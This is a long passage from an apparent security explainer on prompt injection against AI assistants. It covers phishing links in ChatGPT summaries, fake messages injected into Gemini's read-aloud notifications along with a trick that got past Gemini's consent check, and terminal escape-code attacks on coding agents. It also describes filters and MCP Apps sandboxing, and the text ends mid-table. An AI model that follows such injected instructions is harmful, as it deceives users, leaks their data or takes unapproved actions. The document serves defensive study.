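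The shares depend on who took part. Copilot Studio in Teams may lead the list partly because many people tested it, so its position doesn't show that it leaks more often than the others. The pairings of agent and app are more informative. Slack appears with both an exposed agent and a less exposed one, which suggests that an agent's developer can reduce the exposure. OpenClaw was exposed on Discord and Telegram but less so on WhatsApp, so the app also affects exposure. This may be because the sender's device normally creates the preview in WhatsApp, and an agent that doesn't create one sends a bare link.

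### What the sender can restrict

The agent's developer controls the code that sends messages, but not how Teams or Telegram displays them. Restrictions in that code apply even when a prompt injection has taken over the model.

One option is to send notifications as plain text. This removes images, as well as links whose visible text hides where they lead. It also removes headings, tables and bold type, which hardly matters in a one-line alert but makes a long briefing harder to read. Plain text doesn't prevent link previews, because messaging apps recognise an address even without markup. It would therefore have stopped the leak in Cowork but not the one in OpenClaw.

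A developer who wants to keep the formatting can remove only the remote images. The application can attach its own pictures and charts, so the message doesn't fetch anything when it opens. The drawbacks are that messages become larger and can't show pictures from the web. Some mail programs block remote images, but a sender can't rely on that, as the Teams case shows.

Link previews have to be turned off separately. Slack lets an app do this for each message it posts, and OpenClaw has a setting for Telegram. Users then lose the titles and pictures, which are useful in a list of articles, although the agent can write out the titles itself. In OpenClaw's optional rich-text mode, the setting also stops Telegram from automatically detecting links and similar elements. Previews can be turned off only where the messaging service allows it. PromptArmor wants services to offer a setting for each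 chat or channel, so that people could turn previews off for an agent and keep them for friends. Even with previews off, users can still click the link, which also sends the data.

Fixed templates go further, because the model no longer writes the notification. The developer writes a sentence such as "Your summary is ready: 12 new messages, 3 need a reply", and code fills in the numbers. An injection might still change the 3 to a 0, but it can't add an address as long as the gaps accept only numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list. If a gap accepts an email's subject line, a stranger can once again write part of the notification. Templates leave out almost nothing useful from alerts that a task has finished or failed, but in a morning briefing they leave out what the messages were about, so the user has to open the assistant to find out.

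Limiting whom an agent can message addresses a different abuse, in which the agent bothers or deceives other people. The Indian Express article *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* reports that researchers at the security firm Zenity tricked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser into messaging dozens of a user's WhatsApp contacts. The researchers presented the work in August 2026, and OpenAI said it had deployed an update against the problem earlier that year.

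An agent that can write only to its own user can't be used for such a campaign. The developer's code has to identify that user by account number, since somebody could copy a display name, and it shouldn't accept a group chat just because the user is in it. OpenClaw sends replies to the app that the request came from, without letting the model choose, and has a setting that disables outbound messages on Telegram. Its allowlists mostly restrict who may give the agent commands, rather than whom the agent may message. The drawback of a strict limit is that the agent can't tell a colleague that the user is running late unless the user has approved the colleague beforehand. The limit also wouldn't have helped in the Cowork case, where the recipient was the right person.

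A limit on how often an agent can message its user keeps an attack or a fault from causing a flood of messages. Too many messages can bury a real warning or teach the user to ignore all of them. OpenClaw has a narrow form of this limit for error messages on Telegram. It can send each distinct error once per waiting period or suppress errors entirely, but by default it sends every one. A cap on all messages could hold back an important one, and an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose. The application can reduce this risk by collecting surplus messages into a digest and exempting a few templates, such as security alerts. A cap does little to prevent leaks, because a single message was enough to leak data in Cowork.

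Web browsers faced a similar problem with notifications from websites. The browser now asks the user for permission before a site can send any, and the user can later withdraw it from one site without affecting the rest. Sites with useful notifications lose some readers as a result. Agents could have a similar permission to notify, separate from the permission to read mail and as easy to withdraw as a browser's. But a browser's permission controls only whether a site may send notifications, and the leaks in Cowork and OpenClaw came from what the messages contained.

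An application can decide whether to ask for approval based on a message's content as well as its recipient. The sending code checks the finished message. If the message is going to the user and contains no remote image or outside address, the application sends it without asking. Otherwise, it asks first. The code has to recognise every form of link or image that the receiving app recognises, or it will fail the way Copilot's link filter did in EchoLeak.

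Some companies use finer rules so that their agents ask about fewer links. OpenAI's agents ask the user about an address only if the system can't confirm that it already exists on the public web, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI* (2026). Anthropic lets Claude's web-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. Willison had been impressed by this design, but his *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in it. For notifications, where links are less essential than in web research, it seems better to ask about every outside address, because this rule leaves less room for error even though users get more questions.

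An approval dialog could also leak data. Microsoft says that Cowork's dialog shows the full content of a mail or Teams message before the user approves it. If such a dialog loaded the message's images, any data in the image addresses would be sent before the user decided. Showing the addresses as text instead would let the user see where the message would send a request, though the preview would look less attractive.

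When a scheduled task runs at night, nobody is there to answer a question about an unexpected link. The application could hold the message until morning, but that would delay the whole briefing. It could instead remove the link or image, send the rest and say that it removed something. The user would then occasionally have to open the assistant to find a missing link. With this approach, PromptArmor's victim would still have received the weekly review in Teams, but without the images.

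## False alerts and links in the assistant's own voice

In the Copilot and Cowork cases, attackers could use the assistant's output to steal private data. The output can also carry an attacker's words to the user, who may then type a password into the wrong site or install a malicious program. Blocking remote images and link previews doesn't prevent this, because the user takes the dangerous step themselves.

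Phishing means posing as somebody trustworthy to get passwords or other secrets. An assistant's summary is useful for this because it may leave out the stranger's name, as in the morning mail example.

### An account warning at the end of a summary

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, shows how this works in ChatGPT. The researchers added instructions to the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then opened the page in Firefox and used a menu command that sends it to ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page.

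The genuine summary helps the attack because the user has just seen the assistant do what they asked. The notice's appearance in ChatGPT's window also helps, because it looks like a warning about the user's ChatGPT account, which is the kind of message online services do send. If the same notice appeared on the project's own page, a reader might wonder how a software project knew about their devices.

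In another version, the researchers replaced the link with a QR code. Scanning it opens the site on a phone, where the usual desktop checks don't apply. At a computer, a user can hover over a link to see where it leads, the employer's software may block known phishing sites, and a password manager may detect that the site is the wrong one.

The phishing is the more serious finding, but the pictures also loaded automatically, so the attacker's server received the user's network address and could record the time ChatGPT produced the answer. Unlike the images in EchoLeak, they had fixed URLs that contained nothing from the user's files or conversation. The title of Permiso's first submission to OpenAI mentioned cross-site scripting and data exfiltration, but the published report doesn't demonstrate a running script or the theft of a conversation.

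Permiso got the same result with an ordinary web page on its own server, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, which only passed the page along. The report shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked, because it doesn't give the number of attempts or name the model that answered.

OpenAI's handling of the report was confused, by Permiso's account. Permiso submitted its findings on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce them. On 1 May, Permiso sent a revised version with more detail, which was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate status suggests that OpenAI knew of a similar problem, but not whether it planned to change anything. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), which appeared two days after Permiso's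 report, mentions no fix, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced one since.

In January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a check for whether an address already exists on the public web. The check didn't stop Permiso's pictures from loading. The pictures' addresses may already have been public, or the check may not have covered this kind of summary.

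The check is little help against phishing even if it works perfectly, because a phishing page can be on the public web. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user.

### How often people meet this

Few web pages contain instructions for language models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one address in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a small number of templates, and both site owners and attackers plant them. Somebody who has an assistant summarise random pages would therefore rarely see a fake alert, but a phisher can send a particular employee a link to an interesting article that contains one.

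Other assistants have had the same weakness. In March 2026, Permiso showed that an email could steer Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. The Hacker News (2026) also describes WebPromptTrap, a flaw in the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article altered the browser's summary, which then led users to approve an authorisation step. The developers have patched the flaw, but it shows that a summary can mislead users about a later approval request.

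Criminals have already exploited people's trust in what appears on ChatGPT's site without using prompt injection, by publishing their own chatbot there. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a campaign that researchers at the security company Huntress discovered. The attackers built a custom GPT, a chatbot that a user configures and publishes on the ChatGPT site, and called it "Plus 5.6" so that it would pass for an official model. It sent visitors to a fake security check, which persuaded them to run a Windows command that could install malware.

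### Gemini and the notifications it reads aloud

*Gemini’s Secret Affair* (3 June 2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes attacks on Google's Gemini voice assistant. A suspicious user can inspect what is on a screen, but someone using a voice assistant may have only the sound to go on. On Android phones, Gemini can read a user's notifications aloud and reply to them. SafeBreach researcher Or Yair found that Gemini might treat the text of a notification as instructions. The attacker didn't need to install anything on the phone, only to send a message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that triggers a notification.

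The injected text could change what Gemini told the user. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message from the victim's manager, asking for research documents to be put in a certain online folder. The attacker didn't have to know a contact's name, because the injection could make Gemini attribute the fake message to a real sender whose notification was waiting.

In ChatGPhish, the victim mistakes an outsider's words for the assistant's, while Gemini's user mistakes them for a colleague's or friend's. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes offers little protection here, since the user believes the assistant is only passing on a message. Yair also points out that people holding their phones can look at their notifications. They are more likely to have Gemini read them aloud when they can't look, for example while driving.

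Yair then tried to make Gemini take actions. SafeBreach had earlier attacked Gemini through calendar invitations containing instructions that took effect only after the user made some ordinary reply. Google had since added protections, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old technique. He inferred, by testing from outside, that the protection probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output. For example, if Gemini had asked whether to open a window and the user said yes, Gemini would open it.

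This check could confirm that the output contained a question, but not that the user had heard or understood it. Yair had Gemini put the real question in a language the victim didn't speak, or in text that the voice skipped, together with a harmless question in English. The victim answered the harmless question, and the software accepted the answer as consent to what the real question asked.

In this way Yair opened internet-connected windows and set up a task that read out the victim's recent messages every evening. He also got Gemini to save a false name for the victim in its long-term memory. That memory belongs to the user's account, so the false name would carry over to the victim's other devices.

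SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the injections and the unauthorised actions. Google made the change on its own servers, so users didn't need to install an update. According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anybody used the technique in a real attack. Users who want to avoid the risk altogether can disconnect Gemini's Utilities app or withdraw its permission to read notifications, but they lose hands-free reading.

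A classifier can miss attacks, and Yair had already found a way around one set of protections. It is unclear from Google's reported fix whether Gemini now links a "yes" to a question more reliably. SafeBreach doubts that such fixes will be enough as long as one model receives the system's instructions and outside text together.

### Why a spoken "yes" proves little

On a screen, a sentence's position, the frame around it and the name above it help show where it came from. An assistant reads everything aloud in the same voice. Listeners can't hear quotation marks, so they can't tell where a message ends and the assistant's comment on it begins unless the assistant makes that clear. *Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin* (2020) made a similar point about the voice assistants of its time. People usually judge whether online content is trustworthy by looking at it, so software that secretly alters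 what an assistant reads out can exploit existing trust.

The consequences of an answer are also harder to check when the question is spoken. A user can reread a written question before pressing the button beside it, but a spoken question is gone by the time the user replies. Gemini opens the microphone automatically after asking something, which encourages a quick answer. The word "yes" doesn't identify the action it approves, so the software has to guess from context, which an attacker may have influenced.

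A spoken form of trusted display would help. The host application would ask its own question in the user's chosen language immediately before opening the microphone, with no text from the model in between. It could also require an answer that names the action, such as "open the window". The user would then know what they were approving, although an earlier false message could still persuade them that opening the window is a good idea. These steps would also make conversation slower and stiffer.

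For actions with serious effects, the application could refuse spoken approval and require a tap on an unlocked screen. A driver would have to stop first, which is a drawback if the action is urgent, but most people can wait until they have parked to change the assistant's memory or schedule a task.

False messages need a different remedy. The application can read the sender's name and words aloud directly from the notification, without involving the model, perhaps in a second voice reserved for quotations. The user would then hear an injected text as a strange message from its actual sender. But Gemini could no longer summarize long group chats, and such summaries are much of the reason for having a language model read notifications.

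### Do people believe an assistant more readily?

Permiso and SafeBreach both argue that people trust content more when an assistant presents it. This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to test it directly. Such an experiment would show the same link or warning to some people in an assistant's answer and to others on a web page or in an email, then compare how many in each group followed it.

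The closest study is *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), in which 15 participants believed they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each participant received advice from both a good chatbot and a malicious one, and the researchers recorded what they did with it. The advice covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus programs, encryption and screen locks. The title, apparently a participant's remark, describes somebody following advice they had recognised as wrong, but 15 people are too few to estimate how common this is. Because the experiment only compares a good chatbot with a bad one, it also can't show whether the same bad advice would have been less effective from another source.

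Research on ordinary websites gives some indirect support. *SusBench* (2025) inserted manipulative elements, such as pop-ups and promotional offers, into websites. In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 29 participants said they had believed these came from the websites, and one said, "I didn't really read into it." People may be just as unlikely to question a notice in a chat window. But they may be more suspicious of an account warning at the end of a page summary, because it is more unusual than the pop-ups shoppers are used to.

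### Source labels

A source label is a note the application adds to show where something came from. The application can't trace individual sentences of a summary to their source, but it can put the page's address above the whole answer.

The application can be more exact about links by comparing every address in the answer with the addresses in the page and marking those that match as the page's own. It would have marked Permiso's phishing link this way. If an address appears neither in the page nor in any other source the application retrieved, the model produced it, and the application should tell the user that too. The application must display these labels outside the text of the answer, because the model can write false labels as well as false alerts.

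Specific labels seem to work better than general ones. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants each rated three texts. Some saw only a banner labeling the text as AI-generated, while others saw a sidebar showing how much of the text had verified sources. The sidebar lowered ratings of fabricated text nearly twice as much as the banner, and it raised ratings of verified text.

Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) were more likely to accept faulty reasoning when it was labeled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance. A label that names a familiar site might similarly reassure users more than it should. Anyone can publish a project on GitHub, so users learn little from the site's name about who wrote the page.

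OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* describes another kind of label, which applies to whole features. It marks network features that introduce risks the industry hasn't fully addressed, especially prompt injection. The label helps someone decide whether to turn a feature on, but it doesn't show which answer contains a stranger's link.

### Link warnings and the full destination

When ChatGPT can't verify that a link is already public, it may show a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog displays the address, warns that the link may share data from the conversation, and lets the user copy or open the link. OpenAI keeps such warnings rare to limit approval fatigue.

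The application would also have to warn about public addresses to protect users from phishing, at least when the addresses come from a summarised page. That would produce many more warnings, most of them about harmless links. It may be better to show the destination beside each link from such a page and keep the dialog for rarer cases. This makes the text less tidy, especially on a phone, but the user doesn't have to dismiss anything.

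The application should show the whole address and emphasise the part that identifies the site's owner, since an attacker can put a familiar company's name elsewhere in the address. Even a full address may not be the final destination, because link shorteners and many ordinary sites forward visitors to another address. In one of SafeBreach's demonstrations, Gemini accepted a domain with a clean record, then followed a redirect that opened Zoom and streamed the victim's video. The application could follow the redirects before showing the link, but that would send a request to a server the attacker may control. It is safer to tell the user that the destination is unknown.

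Many users probably won't study the address. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) investigates a more forceful approach, requiring people to complete a small task that makes them examine a link's address. It cites a paper that, according to its title, found that showing suspicious details in email headers doesn't improve phishing detection. A task demands more attention than a printed address, but few people would tolerate one for every link in a summary.

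When OpenAI's software detects that an agent is about to send information from the conversation to an outside site, it can show the user that information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. A warning about a phishing link can't show the user what would be stolen, because the user hasn't typed the password yet.

### Alerts that the model cannot imitate

If Gemini summarises a file containing malicious instructions and a defence stops them, the user sees a security notification with a "Learn more" link (Google, 2025). An attacker would want to imitate this kind of message, and could do so in the same summary that might have triggered a genuine one.

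Browsers dealt with a similar problem by preventing websites from changing some parts of the window. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats the address bar as trusted because no site can write into it. It calls a region user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change its contents. An assistant's answer to a question about an outside page fits that description, even though the assistant's developer owns the window.

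System alerts therefore belong outside the answer area, for example in a strip at the top of the window that only the application's code can fill. A special colour or icon inside the answer is weaker protection, because bold type, a warning symbol and a picture may be enough to make a passable copy unless the renderer blocks them in the model's output. The strip takes up space, which matters on a phone. A voice assistant could reserve a short sound for system alerts, as long as no message or model output can play it.

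When a style is reserved for real alerts, users can recognize a fake one only by noticing that the style is missing. They have to know that real alerts never appear in the assistant's answers, and remember this while reading a message meant to alarm them. The developer can make this easier by never putting account warnings in the chat and never linking from an alert to a sign-in page. A real alert would instead ask users to open their account settings. Some users would then respond more slowly to a real break-in, or not check at all.

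### Summaries without clickable links

The strictest option is to make nothing from the summarised text clickable. The renderer prints addresses as plain text and removes pictures, and the application adds one link, back to the page the user asked about. In Permiso's demonstration, the fake notice would still have appeared, but the victim would have had to copy the address by hand and would have had no QR code to scan.

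This matters little when somebody wants the gist of an article, but it is a bigger nuisance when they want the links themselves, as in a list of hotels or research papers. As a compromise, the application could send the user to the place in the original page where the link appears, so they can judge it in context, though this takes an extra click. If the link isn't visible there, the application should leave it out of the summary. The application could also give the model only the text that a human reader would see. Khodayari and Acharya found about 70% of injected instructions in parts of a page that browsers don't display, so this would remove many of them, though an attacker can also put instructions in visible text.

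None of these restrictions blocks a false statement that works without a link. If the assistant falsely tells an employee on the way to work that the manager wants some documents in a certain folder, the employee can put them there an hour later from an office computer. The assistant is no longer involved by then, so stopping the transfer depends on the employer's rules about sharing files with outsiders, or on a call to the manager.

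## Control codes in terminal output

A terminal is the text window in which programmers type commands and read results. Several widely used coding agents run in one, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Plain text shown in a terminal can contain active content, whereas a chat window that shows an assistant's answer as plain text loads no pictures and opens no links.

A terminal receives a single stream of characters. It displays most of them and carries out the rest as commands. A control character is a single character that acts as a command, such as one that rings a bell or moves the cursor back to the start of the line. An escape sequence is a longer command, which normally begins with the "escape" character and continues with ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Escape sequences can change the colour of text, move the cursor, clear the screen, create a clickable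 link or, in some terminals, write to the clipboard. Programs use them to draw menus and progress bars. The terminal can't distinguish a program's own sequences from those in a stranger's text that the program has printed.

### An old weakness reaches language models

MITRE's *CWE-150*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, dates such attacks to at least 1994. The usual cause is a program that prints text from outside sources without checking it. Kubectl, a tool for managing clusters of servers, printed unchecked event messages from the cluster (CVE-2021-25743), and Git, the version control program, printed unchecked messages from the server it was connected to (CVE-2024-52005).

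An agent prints much more outside text than either of these, and the model can add control codes of its own. In November 2024, Leon Derczynski described how language models can output the escape character. Johann Rehberger followed up in December with *Terminal DiLLMa* on Embrace The Red, for which he wrote a small program that had GPT-4o summarise a file or web page and printed the answer in a terminal. Instructions hidden in the page led the model to write control codes that changed colours, moved the cursor and cleared the screen.

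Other effects were more serious. In the VS Code editor's built-in terminal, the answer could include a link with private data in its address, although the editor asked before opening it. Some terminals let the answer write text to the clipboard. Most of those Rehberger tested removed the final line break from this text, but in the others a command could run as soon as the user pasted it.

A flaw in Apple's Terminal meant that a control sequence could make it look up a domain name without the user clicking anything. Such a lookup normally reaches a server run by the domain's owner, so the owner would receive any private data in the name, much as with private data in an image's address.

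The model sometimes needed several tries to produce the codes. Rehberger got more reliable results when the model could run code, or when the outside text already contained the codes and the model only had to repeat them. MITRE revised its entry in April 2026 to cover language models. It rates neutralising the codes before the output reaches the terminal as highly effective. It gives a lower rating to removing escape codes from a model's vocabulary, which has limited effect because the model may still assemble them from smaller pieces.

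### What the model reads and what the person sees

*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, describes attacks on Claude Code through outside tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that host applications use to connect agents to outside tool servers. The company found that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter tool descriptions or output.

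In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a tool returned a description of the user's computers that included a sentence in white text on a white background. The user could not see the sentence, but the model still received it. When the user later asked a question, the model recommended downloading software from the attacker's server. Trail of Bits also showed that a tool could overwrite text already on the screen, clear the screen, or show one address while linking to another.

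The first three of these tricks work because the terminal carries out the control codes and shows the person only the result, while the model receives the whole text, including the parts the terminal has hidden or overwritten. A user who checks every tool result on the screen can therefore miss an instruction that the model has read. Invisible Unicode characters have the same effect without control codes, since a model may read them while a person sees nothing.

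Programmers face a similar problem on GitHub, where an agent usually receives the raw text of a page while a person sees the formatted version. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a project's maintainer and their agent can in effect be reading different documents.

### A filter that shows what it stops

Crush, an open-source coding agent, has a short four-step filter that makes control codes in tool results visible. Ayman Bagabas wrote it, and the full code is in a later commit, Hoxha's *Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences*.

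1. **Decode.** The filter converts Windows line endings to ordinary ones, splits the text into lines and reads each line from left to right.
2. **Recognise.** A library function takes the next complete unit, which is either a visible character or an entire control sequence, and reports how many columns it occupies on the screen.
3. **Keep.** Line breaks and anything at least one column wide pass through unchanged. This covers Japanese as well as English text.
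4. **Show the rest.** Control codes have no width. The filter replaces each one with ordinary characters that spell it out, printed faintly. A command to clear the screen becomes a few grey symbols, and the screen stays as it was.

The filter removes nothing and prints each unit either as it is or spelled out, so the user can see that a tool result contained something odd, and where. Bagabas, in *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool*, gives the more ordinary reason that the content displays correctly and is easier to read.

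The filter covers only tool results, so the program needs to filter the model's answers elsewhere. The filter's tests cover colour codes, single control characters and Japanese text, but not invisible Unicode characters. The width rule should catch invisible characters that stand alone, but it might miss one attached to a visible character.

Filtering only the display doesn't change what the model reads. The application could also give the model the cleaned text that it shows the user. This would occasionally cause problems, for example when a programmer asks the agent to find a stray control character in a file. The agent would see the character spelled out in visible symbols and might write those symbols back into the file.

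### How incomplete filters miss cases

Trail of Bits suggests replacing every escape character with a placeholder because, it says, all sequences that modern terminals recognise begin with one. This is easy to implement and would have stopped the attacks in its report. But some terminals also accept sequences that begin with other control characters. The code for AtomCode, another open-source coding agent, removes both forms (Docs.rs, *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*). Replacing escape characters also leaves in single control characters such as backspace.

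AtomCode's filter also has gaps. It keeps the carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so later text can overwrite what was there. MITRE's entry gives the carriage return as an example of whitespace that a filter might allow. Whether this is dangerous in AtomCode depends on how the rest of the program draws the text. Crush would show a carriage return as visible text unless it was part of a line ending. AtomCode also lets invisible Unicode characters through. LangChain's *sanitize control chars*, documentation for a function in the company's coding agent, describes removing these characters and then replacing any remaining control characters with spaces.

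Removing control codes can itself hide text. Some sequences continue until a closing mark, and AtomCode's filter deletes everything up to that mark. If the mark is missing, the filter deletes the rest of the text it was given, which an attacker could use to keep a warning off the screen. Another program's filter, also published on Docs.rs, limits how much text an unclosed sequence can remove.

MITRE lists a related case in which an application removed the control codes from a file's name when it asked the user for access, but used the original name afterwards. The user could therefore grant access to a different file from the one shown. Displaying the codes as visible text would have shown that the name was unusual.

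Filters also fail when they recognise only some of the sequences in a family. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) reported that tool titles could carry control codes into OpenClaw's approval prompts and permission logs. The developers began cleaning the titles at their source and widened a filter that had been too narrow.

A list of forbidden commands also goes out of date, because terminals keep gaining new commands. iTerm2, a terminal for the Mac, uses escape sequences to communicate with a helper program on remote computers. The security company Calif found that iTerm2 also accepted these messages from ordinary output, as if they came from the helper. A list written before this feature existed might have missed them, but a filter that passes only visible characters and line breaks would have stopped them.

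### Terminal agents in late 2026

Claude Code now blocks control characters in places where it once let them reach the terminal, but Anthropic (2026) was still closing gaps in October, according to its changelog. Many of the fixes cover routes that earlier filtering had missed. Around July, Anthropic noted that a new release stopped control bytes in background agents' output from reaching the screen. An August release fixed a flaw that let tabs or invisible characters hide part of a command in the approval dialog, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026).

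On 2 October Anthropic fixed a built-in GitHub query command that had sent control characters from file names and error messages to the terminal. Three days later Claude Code began refusing to run shell commands in skills if they contain control characters other than tabs and line breaks, and it now shows a message saying where the characters are. Since 14 October it has also ignored any skill whose file or folder name contains hidden or direction-changing characters, until someone renames the file or folder.

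Refusing text that contains control codes is stricter than cleaning it, and suits commands and file names. They rarely have a good reason to contain control codes, and a cleaned version might no longer do what its author intended. But a program's output often contains colour codes for harmless reasons, so an agent that refused all such tool results would be of little use to programmers.

Claude Code can pass its results to other programs as JSON. Since a change on 26 October, it writes more control and invisible characters in that output as visible codes, which are harmless when someone prints the raw JSON in a terminal. The receiving program turns the codes back into the original characters, so it must filter the text again before displaying it.

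These entries show that the developer takes the problem seriously, but also that text can reach the screen by many separate routes. A changelog lists individual changes, so it doesn't show whether a single filter now covers all the routes. One filter at the last point before the terminal would be easier to check than a filter on each route. But the application's own menus and colours also pass through that point, so the filter has to run while the program can still distinguish its own text from the rest.

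### Colour, progress bars and links

Spelling out every control code in outside text makes some output worse. The most noticeable loss is colour, since programmers are used to seeing failed tests in red and successful ones in green. AtomCode permits colour codes only in text that the application itself has written, even though these codes can't move the cursor or send data. According to a comment in its code, a model could use colour to hide content, or to imitate the application's own signs by putting a green tick next to a false statement.

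The application can restore much of the colour itself. Crush highlights source code after filtering it, so the colours come from Crush, not the file. This works less well for the output of an unfamiliar program, because the application can't identify which lines indicate a failure.

A program usually draws a progress bar by returning to the start of the line and printing a new version over the old one. If the application spells out every control code, a long download could fill the screen with grey symbols. The application could instead run the output through a simulated screen in memory and show only the final result. This would again hide overwritten text from the user, so the application should give the model the same final result. For most tasks the user loses little, because they care more about whether the download finished than about watching it.

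Clickable links are harder to give up. Codex CLI used to print a link's address in parentheses, and users had to copy it by hand. Since version 0.136, it has made links clickable in terminals that support them. Vaughan (2026) calls this the release's most visible improvement for daily users in *Codex CLI v0.136 Release Guide*. The application can remove all escape sequences from the model's output, check the link's address and then create the clickable link itself.

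Code that creates terminal links must also clean the text it puts in them. Claude HUD, an add-on for Claude Code, built its links from the name of the current folder and the address of a code branch without cleaning either. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-47090*, a malicious name could inject codes that forged a prompt or wrote to the clipboard. The flaw's severity score was only 2.4 out of 10, but it shows how allowing links can also let in forbidden codes.

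Even a correctly built link needs its full address beside it, just as a link in a page summary does. Anthropic's VS Code extension goes further for a few sensitive addresses. Since 6 November, when Claude's replies link to Claude's own sign-in, connector or API addresses, the extension shows those links as text, and they no longer open in the browser.

A filter that deletes all invisible Unicode characters can also damage legitimate text, mainly for people who write in certain scripts. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep letters apart, some emoji consist of several symbols joined by another, and text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English may need direction marks. It seems reasonable for an application to spell out or refuse every invisible character in commands, file names and addresses. In ordinary prose, it could allow the joining characters where the script needs them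 and spell out the rest.

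## Interfaces and forms supplied by outside tool servers

Since January 2026, several chat applications have let outside tool servers supply small web pages that appear within a conversation, where the user can click and type. Whoever runs the server writes the page's code, so the host application deliberately runs an outsider's code and has to limit what that code can reach. A terminal agent can make outside text harmless by displaying invisible characters as visible text, but that method doesn't work for these pages because they are meant to run as programs.

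### Why developers want working pages in a chat

Exploring data through text is slow. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's launch announcement for these pages describes a tool that returns hundreds of rows from a database. The model can summarise them, but a user who wants to sort by revenue, see only last week's rows or open row 47 has to write another prompt each time. In an embedded table, the user can do each of these with a click. Model Context Protocol's overview also describes a sales map with regions the user can open, and a form for deploying software. The form has dozens of settings that depend on one another, which the model would otherwise have to ask about one by one.

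If the agent sent a link to an ordinary website instead, the user would have to leave the conversation, and the website would need its own login system. An embedded page can call the server's tools through the host application. It can also request that the host use another service the user has connected, for example to schedule a meeting. These connections make the page both more useful and more dangerous than a browser tab.

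### What the page could do without restrictions

Browsers let a script read whatever belongs to the origin it runs under. If the host application pasted the server's page into its own, the page's scripts would run under the host's origin. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, gives the example of an app that reads the data ChatGPT keeps in the user's browser and sends it to the app developer's server. The app could also read some of ChatGPT's cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise a signed-in user.

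Such a page could read the conversation on the screen, change the assistant's answers or press the button under an approval question. It could do this without a prompt injection, because the model wouldn't be involved.

### How MCP Apps restricts the page

MCP Apps is the first official extension of the Model Context Protocol. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *SEP-1865* on 21 November 2025, and the stable specification is dated 26 January 2026. MCP Apps builds on the community project MCP-UI and OpenAI's Apps SDK. The launch announcement lists Claude, Goose and a test version of Visual Studio Code as the first hosts, with ChatGPT following the same week. The overview now also includes Microsoft 365 Copilot.

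A server has to declare its pages in advance. Each tool's description can name a template, the page that will show the tool's results. The host can fetch the template when it connects to the server, check it for obviously malicious code and block templates it recognises as bad. In MCP-UI, the page arrived with the tool's result. *MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and Chafik, 2025) describes this as more convenient for server developers but harder to review.

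A review of the template can still miss a lot, because the reviewer sees it without the data that will fill it later. The template may also load scripts from another site, whose owner can change them after the review.

When the model calls the tool, the host displays the template in a sandboxed iframe, a web page embedded in another page that it can't read or change. The embedded page also can't access the host's cookies or stored data, or redirect the whole window to another site.

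The server also declares which sites the page needs, with separate lists for connections, for resources such as images and scripts, and for further embedded pages. The host turns these lists into a content security policy and must not permit any site the server didn't declare. If the server declares nothing, the page can't contact any outside site directly.

Microsoft wrote Copilot's list of permitted sites, but the outside developer writes the list for a tool server's interface. A malicious server can declare its own site, though it hardly needs to, because an ordinary tool call can send it whatever the user types. The list is more useful when the server isn't malicious but someone else has injected code into its page, because that code can't contact a site the server didn't declare.

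The page communicates with the host through structured messages, which the host can log. The page can use these messages to request that the host call a tool, open a link, add a message to the conversation or change the background information the model receives. The log doesn't cover requests the page sends directly to declared sites, so it is an incomplete record of where data went.

A click in the page can start a tool call without a decision by the model, though the host may ask the user for consent first. Servers can reserve some tools for the page, such as one that refreshes a chart, and the host must then leave them out of the model's list of tools. The host must also reject any call from the page to a tool reserved for the model.

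The page can send a message that adds text to the conversation in the user's role. The specification recommends that the host preserve this role, and asking the user first is optional. An outside server could therefore add words that the model receives as the user's own. This is a more direct way to influence the model than an injection in an email, because developers train models to follow their users. The page can also change the model's background information without the user seeing it, because the host isn't required to show such changes. It would be safer for the host to display both kinds of text under the server's name and give them to the model as outside content. A "Choose this room" button might then work less smoothly, because the model would be less likely to act on it.

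### What the specification requires and what it leaves to the host

The specification separates what a host must do from what it should or may do. The table sorts the rules that matter most for security.

| Matter | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
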